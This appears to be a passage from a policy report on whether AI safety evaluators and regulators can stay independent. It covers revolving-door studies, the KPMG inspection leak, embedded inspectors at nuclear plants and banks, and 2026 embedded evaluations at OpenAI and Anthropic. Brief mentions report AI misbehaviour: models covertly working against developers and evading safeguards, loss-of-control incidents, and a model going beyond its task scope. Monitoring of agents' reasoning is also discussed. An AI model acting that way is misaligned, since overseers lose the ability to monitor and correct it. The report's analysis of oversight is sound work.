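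Credit analysts show a similar but smaller effect. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had rated. It found that, compared with other agencies' ratings, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but not the ratings of other companies. Their ratings of future employers also became less informative about credit quality, which suggests that the higher ratings did not come from knowing those companies better. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, which is modest.

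Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) studies 245 analysts at Moody's. According to ProMarket, analysts who left for investment banks rated their future employers' securities no less accurately, on average, than other analysts did. But in their last year at Moody's, their ratings of those securities began to get less accurate. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that Kempf also found this group more accurate overall, so an agency that banned such moves might lose some of its best analysts to prevent a problem concentrated in their final months.

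The newest study, Miller and Curry's *From Prosecutor to Partner* (2026), followed 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate defendants between 2001 and mid-2025. When the prosecutor later went into private practice, companies had a 37% chance of a lenient outcome, such as a dismissal or an agreement not to prosecute, compared with 30% otherwise, and their fines were about $28,500 smaller. The difference was clearest when a large law firm, the most desirable kind of future employer, defended the company.

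Miller and Curry don't claim that the hope of a job caused the leniency. Supervisors don't assign cases at random, and prosecutors who prefer negotiation may be more likely to choose private practice. The gap remained after controlling for law school, experience and district, but those controls don't account for temperament.

### Evidence of toughness

At the SEC, the American securities regulator, by contrast, lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher while in government. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. A move from the median to the 75th percentile in the new firm's specialisation in such defence work went with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher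 likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

More able lawyers may both win bigger cases and get better jobs, though this would not explain why only the specialist firms' recruits stood out. A more serious limitation is that the SEC doesn't publish the cases it investigates and drops. The safest way for a lawyer to help a future employer's client would have been never to bring charges, and the study's data would not show this. deHaan and colleagues also found some weaker outcomes among lawyers based in Washington, close to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

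*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examined when bank supervisors changed jobs. It used the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators, collected from a professional networking site, according to Cochrane (2014), an economist who discussed the paper on his blog. More people left regulation in periods of intense enforcement, when banks presumably needed staff who knew the rules. If banks hired supervisors as a reward for leniency, more supervisors should have left for banks when enforcement was weak.

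This pattern fits regulatory schooling better than a trade in favours, but it doesn't show whether individual decisions were impartial. Departures could still have risen with enforcement even if a third of the supervisors who left had been lenient with their next employer. Schooling can also do harm, because an official who plans to sell her knowledge of the rules gains from making them more complicated than necessary.

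These studies conflict partly because they had different data. The patent and credit studies could match a decision to the firm that later hired the official, and both found favouritism towards that firm. deHaan and colleagues mostly measured general toughness. The skill employers want also seems to matter. A law firm that defends clients in court wants someone who wins cases, whereas Miller and Curry suggest that large firms hire former prosecutors to negotiate settlements, a skill that a prosecutor can show by settling.

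AI developers' security teams want people who can find dangerous flaws, while their policy teams want people who get on well with regulators. An evaluator who hopes to join a security team therefore has a reason to find as many flaws as possible, but an official who hopes to join a policy team has a reason to be agreeable. This means the revolving door is probably less dangerous among technical testers than among the senior officials who decide what to do about their findings.

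### KPMG and the stolen inspection plans

A company may also hire an overseer for their knowledge of the next inspection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, picks a sample of each large firm's audits every year. It keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspection so that the firm can't tidy up the files.

KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect it for the PCAOB. According to the SEC, he brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year, and shared them with senior colleagues. KPMG then hired Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector. In 2016 and 2017 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, passed her more of the board's inspection plans. KPMG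 staff used the 2016 plans to go back over audits while they could still revise the paperwork.

The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner reported receiving advance warning of an inspection. The firm told the PCAOB and dismissed those involved. American authorities charged six people in 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training tests.

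The PCAOB checks the auditors who check companies, and a leak at this second tier of oversight is especially damaging. If an AI evaluator completes ten audits a year and knows which two a back-checker will repeat, it can do those two carefully and skimp on the other eight. The back-checker will then find excellent work, and the regulator will trust the evaluator more.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a secret test. A developer that hired someone who knew the questions could train its next model to answer them. Whenever an employee left for a developer, an evaluation body would have to assume a possible leak and replace the tests that person had seen, and a good test takes months to build.

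### The pay gap in AI

According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, and those with a law degree could start at up to $160,000 in private practice. Miller and Curry report a wider gap for prosecutors. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, compared with about $550,000 for a junior partner at a top law firm and $1.9 million for a partner who shares in the profits.

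The pay gap in AI is at least as wide as the one for prosecutors. Federal pay rules keep most American government specialists below about $200,000 a year. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts paying £65,000 to £145,000. Anthropic was then offering research engineers more than $300,000 plus shares, and the Wall Street Journal reported late that year that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A typical specialist would earn less, because a few very large awards raise that average, and the shares could also fall in value.

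Suppose an evaluator earning $200,000 a year could earn $1 million a year at a developer, including shares, and would stay there for three years. J, her total gain in pay, is then $2.4 million. If softening a report raised her chance of an offer by five percentage points, it would be worth $120,000 to her. That is more than half of the smallest bribe in the earlier table on mandates, and she would not risk prison. If a brilliant discovery raised her chance by eight points, it would be worth $192,000, and she would gain more by being strict.

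### Who has moved where

The public record contains many moves between developers, institutes and evaluators. The table lists some of the best known.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Barnes | OpenAI | Founder of METR |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the research group from which METR grew | Head of AI safety at the American institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Chief scientist at the British institute |
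| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer at the British institute |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Founder of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute | Anthropic |

No public evidence suggests that any of them favoured a past or future employer. All but Kelly moved from a developer into oversight, while the studies of favouritism concern people moving the other way. The little evidence on people who arrive from industry is reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in the cases of SEC lawyers who had come from private firms, though this part of their data was small. A former employee also knows which records a developer keeps and which questions it would prefer not to answer.

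But people who leave a developer often keep friends there. Christiano had also been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and stepped down when he joined the institute. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. Such ties are common in a small field and mostly harmless, but they make it harder for an evaluator to write that a friend's team has been careless, which is one route to cultural capture.

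American conflict-of-interest law treats a spouse's shares as the official's own, but friendship is much harder to regulate because an agency can't forbid its staff to have friends in the only industry where they have worked. The agency could instead ask a second reviewer from outside their social circle, perhaps a security specialist from banking or aviation, to read the evidence behind every favourable decision.

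### Cooling-off periods, share sales and recusal

A cooling-off period temporarily bars a former official from certain jobs or work. The rules are often narrower than they sound. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally appear before the agency for a year, but he could still advise colleagues and clients "behind the scenes", as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out.

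If Sweet had been barred for a year from joining any firm he had inspected, his list of 2015 inspections would have been almost useless to KPMG. The ban would not have stopped Wada, who leaked plans while he still worked at the board. To prevent leaks by someone in his position, the board needed to limit who could see the list and to take staff off a firm's inspections as soon as they began seeking work there.

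American federal law already requires officials to step aside from a company's affairs while they negotiate a job with it. The findings on credit analysts support this rule, since the problem appeared shortly before they left. The patent study shows the rule's limits, because examiners favoured firms that never hired them, and the rule doesn't cover an official who is only hoping for an offer.

Shares are a bigger problem for people who arrive from a developer. A researcher who joins a regulator while holding $3 million of her old employer's stock would lose $300,000 if a bad report cut the share price by 10%, which is more than her new annual salary. Requiring her to sell the stock would remove this conflict. When the British government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth in 2023 to chair the taskforce that became its AI institute, it announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings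 in companies building foundation models. The United States lets officials who must sell shares postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in approved assets, which makes the requirement easier to accept.

Officials can't always sell their shares, however. Private companies often restrict when and to whom their shares can be sold, and employees usually have to wait several months after a stock-market listing to sell. Until officials can sell, they can instead recuse themselves, taking no part in decisions about that company. This works in a large agency, but if three of an agency's six senior evaluators came from the same developer, only the three who know that developer least can evaluate it.

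All these rules make public service less attractive, and AI regulators already struggle to recruit. Even bank regulators have found it harder to keep staff. Of the people who began working in regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The most educated left soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that limiting job moves could make good people even harder to attract and keep. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results alone don't justify a ban.

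A two-year ban on working for any developer after leaving the agency would probably do more harm than good in AI. Specialists would give up two years of high pay, and they would be worth less to later employers because their technical skills become outdated quickly. Many of the best candidates would not apply, and the agency would then depend more on developers' own explanations of their models.

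Narrower rules protect almost as much, with fewer drawbacks. A former official could join a developer straight away but not work on any model she had reviewed, and for a year or two she could not contact her old agency on the company's behalf. For the few people who know secret tests or inspection plans, a full ban of six to twelve months is reasonable, and the agency should pay them during it. If ten such people left each year on salaries of $200,000, paying them for a full year would cost $2 million. That is a fifth of the American centre's present budget and 2% of what the June 2026 draft bill would have authorised.

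## Can evaluators working inside a developer stay independent?

An embedded evaluator sees more of a developer than any other overseer, but she shares an office with the people she assesses and relies on them to explain what she finds. American regulators have decades of experience with overseers who work inside businesses such as nuclear plants, banks and an aircraft maker.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

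The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most sites have at least two inspectors, whom the NRC employs and pays. Federal rules require plants to give them free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years to limit familiarity.

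These rules did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had spread for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The operator had misled the NRC about the lid's condition and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

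NRC headquarters had also let the plant run past the date its own staff had set for checking the lid. The agency's inspector general found that it did so largely to spare the company money. An inspector with full access can miss a problem that nobody shows her, and even a good inspector achieves little if her superiors are reluctant to act.

### Bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person he interviewed said they "saw the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

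Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012 but denied that her findings were the reason. A court threw out her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so it never decided whose account was right.

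Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one recording, after examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal, a colleague worried that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future. He wanted the bank to keep sharing information, which is reasonable for an examiner, but this gave him a reason to go easy on it even though nobody had offered him anything.

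### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its own employees did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had known of problems with the aircraft and had not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each of these employees and by banning managers from interfering with their work.

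Embedded AI evaluators are more independent than Boeing's certifiers but less independent than the bank examiners. Boeing's certifiers work for Boeing, while embedded evaluators work for someone other than the developer. But the developer invites them and can set the terms of their visit, whereas the New York Fed does not need Goldman's permission to examine it. If examiners with legal powers and secure salaries grew deferential, evaluators who have neither could well do the same.

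### The first reviews inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluation in AI began with short visits. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, in an exercise that METR's *Updates* lists under March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

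From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test how the company monitors its own AI agents. Under terms reported by Reuters, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. The evaluators found several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In Gujarat's pollution audits, by contrast, independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.

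METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The account doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the transcripts deliberately, and the researchers praised the access they eventually received. But if they had stayed only two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

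### September's pledges and October's dismissals

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause is normal in commercial contracts, but it would cover almost everything an embedded evaluator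 learns.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that a manager told him he was being dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

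Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Korbak himself suspected that OpenAI was instead reacting to his repeated warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI rejected these accounts. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the researchers were dismissed for raising safety concerns, and declined to discuss details because they generally keep employment matters private. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing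 it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence isn't enough to settle this dispute. Both sides have a reputation to protect, and without particulars, outsiders can't tell whether the three leaked information or the accusation was a pretext. Either way, an engineer who reads that METR's main contact lost his job over his communication with METR will probably be more careful about what she tells the next evaluator. If the three did break a clear rule, OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing it, so that other staff would know what they can safely share.

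### Anthropic's three tiers

When Anthropic let in METR's six-member team in October, it also announced three tiers of access for evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

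Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction required by Anthropic was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team must also keep its work from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

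SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

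Starting a new evaluator with limited access is sensible because neither side knows how the other works. But the tiers also give the evaluator a reason to please the developer, who decides whether to promote it. SecureBio's first review is partly a test of whether it should move to the second tier. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing its criteria for promotion, such as secure handling of data and a record of accurate technical work, and letting someone outside the company apply them.

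Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The New York Fed's experience makes the comparison less reassuring. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will inevitably leave some areas unreviewed. Krell may have a commercial interest in this criticism, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

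### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, which AI companies voluntarily signed with President Trump in September. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory.

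The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and coverage by Mowshowitz. A dash marks a term that these sources did not report. Reinforcement learning trains a model using rewards.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
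|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, not yet agreed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
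| Who approves the evaluator's staff | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| Who approves interviews | OpenAI selects employees; Apollo can suggest names | — | — | OpenAI decides on access |
| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | — | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
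| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Conflict disclosure and cooling-off | — | — | — | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts; Transluce will report its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard; no cooling-off period announced |

Apollo's term on unfavourable findings protects it from the crudest interference, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, and much of the evidence for an embarrassing finding will be confidential. If OpenAI removes the five transcripts that support a conclusion, for example, the conclusion stays in the report but readers have to take it on trust. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

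Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad result from the board, though the public still depends on what the board does with it.

#### Does the access match the pledge?

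Many AI safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues this in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

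Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's review is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. These are fair points about a first phase. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, so at least one of the four agreements doesn't meet the pledge.

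#### The offer for Goodfire

The Information reported, according to Mowshowitz, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in the evaluator's favour, because its owners gave up a very large sum to stay separate, but OpenAI may try again.

If a second offer were worth $1 billion more to Goodfire's owners than remaining independent, a harsh report that lowered the chance of that offer by five percentage points would cost them $50 million on average. They would have a financial reason to avoid one even if OpenAI never mentioned an offer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work anyway, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. That is a bigger problem if OpenAI cites the work as independent assurance than if OpenAI describes it as technical help.

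The cooling-off periods proposed for auditors usually apply to individuals who change jobs. A similar rule for companies could bar a developer from buying or investing in its evaluator during a review and for a year afterwards. The rule would restrict developers little, because one that wanted to buy or invest in an evaluator for its skills could still hire a different firm to do the review.

### Dependence without payment

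An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR and Redwood were unusually open about this after the Hugging Face investigation. They said they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that, in drafting, editing and redacting the report, their judgement had been shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents.

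Segarra's colleague had a very similar worry about Goldman Sachs. It can affect even the most public-spirited evaluator, because the future access she wants to protect benefits the public. Suppose she expects to carry out five more reviews of a developer, and a blunt report would raise the chance of exclusion by 10 percentage points. By being blunt, she would lose half a future review on average. If softer wording would reduce the current report's value by only a fifth, softening it looks like the responsible choice. But she can make the same calculation at the next review and the one after that.

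Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Outsiders can't easily detect when an evaluator has softened a report, since the facts in it may all be correct.

METR's record at Anthropic is the best evidence that evaluators working inside a developer don't inevitably hold back criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access. On 5 November METR published its review of the same section in the next risk report. According to NPR, METR's account of how much Anthropic uses AI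 to speed up model development alarmed some people in the field.

METR did not lose its access over a critical report, at least at one company that wanted credit for openness. METR was also in a strong position, because excluding it would have made news. A smaller organisation hoping for its first embedded contract has more reason to be careful.

A developer can also withdraw or delay access in the middle of a review. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which discourages unreasonable refusals. But a developer can limit a review through delay alone. If it takes two weeks to answer a request for records, it has used up a third of a six-week review.

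Evaluators also rely on the developer's staff and equipment. Employees can tell evaluators which records are misleading or where to look next, so a developer that chooses the interviewees also influences what evaluators investigate. Evaluators who use the developer's laptops must trust it not to track which files they open, because that would reveal which problem they suspect.

The amount of material is also a problem. According to Mother Jones, METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Evaluators who are short of time will rely more on the developer's own summary of events. This is close to the information capture Wagner described, and it can happen even if the developer hands over everything in good faith.

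### Which limits do secrecy and security justify?

Developers give two main reasons for restricting embedded evaluators: trade secrets could reach competitors, and attackers could steal sensitive information from evaluators with weaker security. Both risks are real. Evaluators often work with several developers, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

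A useful test of a restriction on evaluators is whether a narrower one would protect the same secret. Requiring them to use company laptops that stay in the building passes fairly easily, because it reduces the risk of theft and still lets them read what they need. So does delaying publication of a security weakness until the developer has fixed it. Details of a model's architecture are valuable to a rival and rarely necessary for judging risk. Anthropic says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when they really matter.

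One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This makes sense for individuals, who can't forget the secrets they have read. If the rule applied to whole organisations, each could work with only one developer at a time and would depend on it even more. The barrier between METR's embedded team and its other staff protects the same secrets without limiting METR to one developer.

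Controls on interviews are much harder to justify. Evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements, so an engineer who explains a problem to one of them has not revealed it to a competitor. Yet the companies have discussed having their employees observe embedded teams. An observer might notice if an evaluator copied a secret, but would also remind the engineer being interviewed that her employer was listening. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff. A developer could allow these and still check the final report for secrets before publication.

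OpenAI's rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it without formal confirmation is more defensible. An employee's casual remark may be wrong, and the company should have a chance to correct it. The rule also lets Apollo publish a fact it can establish independently and disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Without those two exceptions, OpenAI could suppress an accurate statement by declining to confirm it.

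Redactions need scrutiny because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Developers may also stretch confidentiality to cover less sensitive material. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an open model and compared a draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how the company had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism. The comparison would probably have been of little value to a competitor.

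Developers may have reasons other than protecting secrets to limit publication. In the week of the November agreements, California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. A published finding could become evidence in such a case or unsettle investors before a share sale. Because a developer can describe almost any internal fact as confidential, it shouldn't be the only judge of its redactions. A neutral reader bound by the same confidentiality terms could compare the original and redacted versions and decide whether each removal protects a secret.

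The terms of the summer pilot allowed the existence of redactions to be kept secret. This is almost never necessary, because a reader who learns that OpenAI removed two paragraphs can't reconstruct them. The November agreements with Apollo and Transluce improve on those terms by letting both organisations say how redactions affected their conclusions.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models goes too far. Delaying publication until release would protect OpenAI's legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased product secret. The ban has no obvious end for a model that is never released. In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back a new Astra model because it went beyond the scope of its tasks. The public has a particular interest in models that a developer considers too unsafe to sell but may continue to use internally. OpenAI could let Transluce publish its findings on such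 models after six months, with the technical details removed.

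## How do the incentives of national officials compare?

National officials (elected politicians, ministers, presidential advisers and senior civil servants) decide what powers and funding an AI regulator gets, and they can often overrule it. The table uses American examples to compare their usual position with that of regulators and auditors.

| | National official | Specialised regulator | Private auditor |
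|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The next election, at most two years away in the House of Representatives | Several years on paper, often fewer in practice | The next contract |
| Pay | $174,000 a year for a member of Congress | Usually below $200,000 | Close to market rates, often less at nonprofits |
| Exposure to donors | Direct and legal, through campaigns | Indirect, through the politicians who appoint and fund it | Philanthropists, for nonprofits |
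| Public accountability | Elections | Courts and legislative hearings | Weak, mostly through reputation and liability |
| Expertise | Broad, with heavy reliance on advisers | Specialised | The most specialised |
| Concern for growth and military advantage | Central to the job | Usually outside its legal purpose | Only through the client's interests |

Senior civil servants don't run for office, but ministers influence their promotion, so electoral pressure reaches them too.

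Regulators and politicians differ most in how a developer can legally help them. A regulator who takes money from a developer risks prison, while a politician can legally benefit from millions of dollars of campaign spending, so the threat of detection and punishment that deters bribes doesn't apply. But politicians also have to face voters, who may want the opposite of what the donors want.

### When should politicians decide?

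In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole compare decisions made by voters, officials who need re-election, and officials whom voters can't remove. They call the last group judges, but most of their argument also applies to a regulator with a secure job.

In their model, society makes one decision before an election and another after it. Each has a right answer, and the option that voters prefer is right with probability p. An official knows the right answer. With probability c she wants what well-informed voters would want, and otherwise the opposite. The table shows the average number of right decisions, out of two, if p were 60% and c were 70%.

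| Who decides | Formula | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2p | 1.20 |
| Insulated official | 2c | 1.40 |
| Politician who always makes the popular choice before the election | p + c | 1.30 |
| Politician who follows her own judgement | c[1 + c + 2p(1 − c)] | 1.44 |

A politician who follows her own judgement does slightly better than an official insulated from elections, because voters can replace her if her first decision makes them doubt her. She will follow her judgement only if making the decision she prefers now matters more to her than another term. If she cares more about staying in office, she panders, and the insulated official is the better choice.

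Politicians make better decisions if voters find out before the next election whether those decisions were right. Suppose re-election is worth twice as much to a politician as making her preferred choice now. If voters have more than a 50% chance of learning the truth before the election, she makes the right decision even if she prefers the wrong one. If the chance is below 25%, she may do what is popular instead.

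Maskin and Tirole conclude that insulated officials are most useful when voters know little about a question, information is hard to get, and a decision's results take a long time to appear. Safety tests of AI models meet all three conditions. But the conclusion holds only if the official is more likely than voters to choose correctly. If developers captured the regulator and c fell from 70% to 55%, she would get only 1.10 decisions right on average, and voters would do better by deciding themselves. Maskin and Tirole also leave campaign money out of the model, which makes politicians look more independent than they are.

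They would still give the most important decisions to elected politicians, who care more about their legacy when the stakes are high and are therefore less likely to pander. They would give insulated officials narrower discretion. For AI, a legislature could decide how much risk the public should accept, and a regulator could decide whether a particular model exceeds it.

Under this model, even a testing institute that can't block a release could be useful. Maskin and Tirole describe independent evaluation boards, such as the office that audits the US government for Congress, as a way to help voters judge politicians. If an institute's published tests raised voters' chance of learning the truth from 20% to 60%, the politician in the example would have a reason to make the right decision. The institute would need to be independent of the politician, who would otherwise have a reason to delay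 an embarrassing report until after the election.

### When is an expert's ambition useful?

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), assume that bureaucrats and politicians are ambitious in different ways. A bureaucrat wants her profession and possible employers to think she is talented, so every improvement in her results helps her, whereas a politician only has to do well enough to win elections.

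Results in their model depend on ability, effort and luck. A measures how widely ability varies among the people who might do the job, and N measures the role of luck. If a good reputation and a term in office are worth the same, the bureaucrat's incentive to work harder is A/(A + N), and the politician's is 1/√(2π(A + N)). In the table, N is 1.

| Task | Variation in ability, A | Bureaucrat's incentive | Politician's incentive |
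|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Difficult | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

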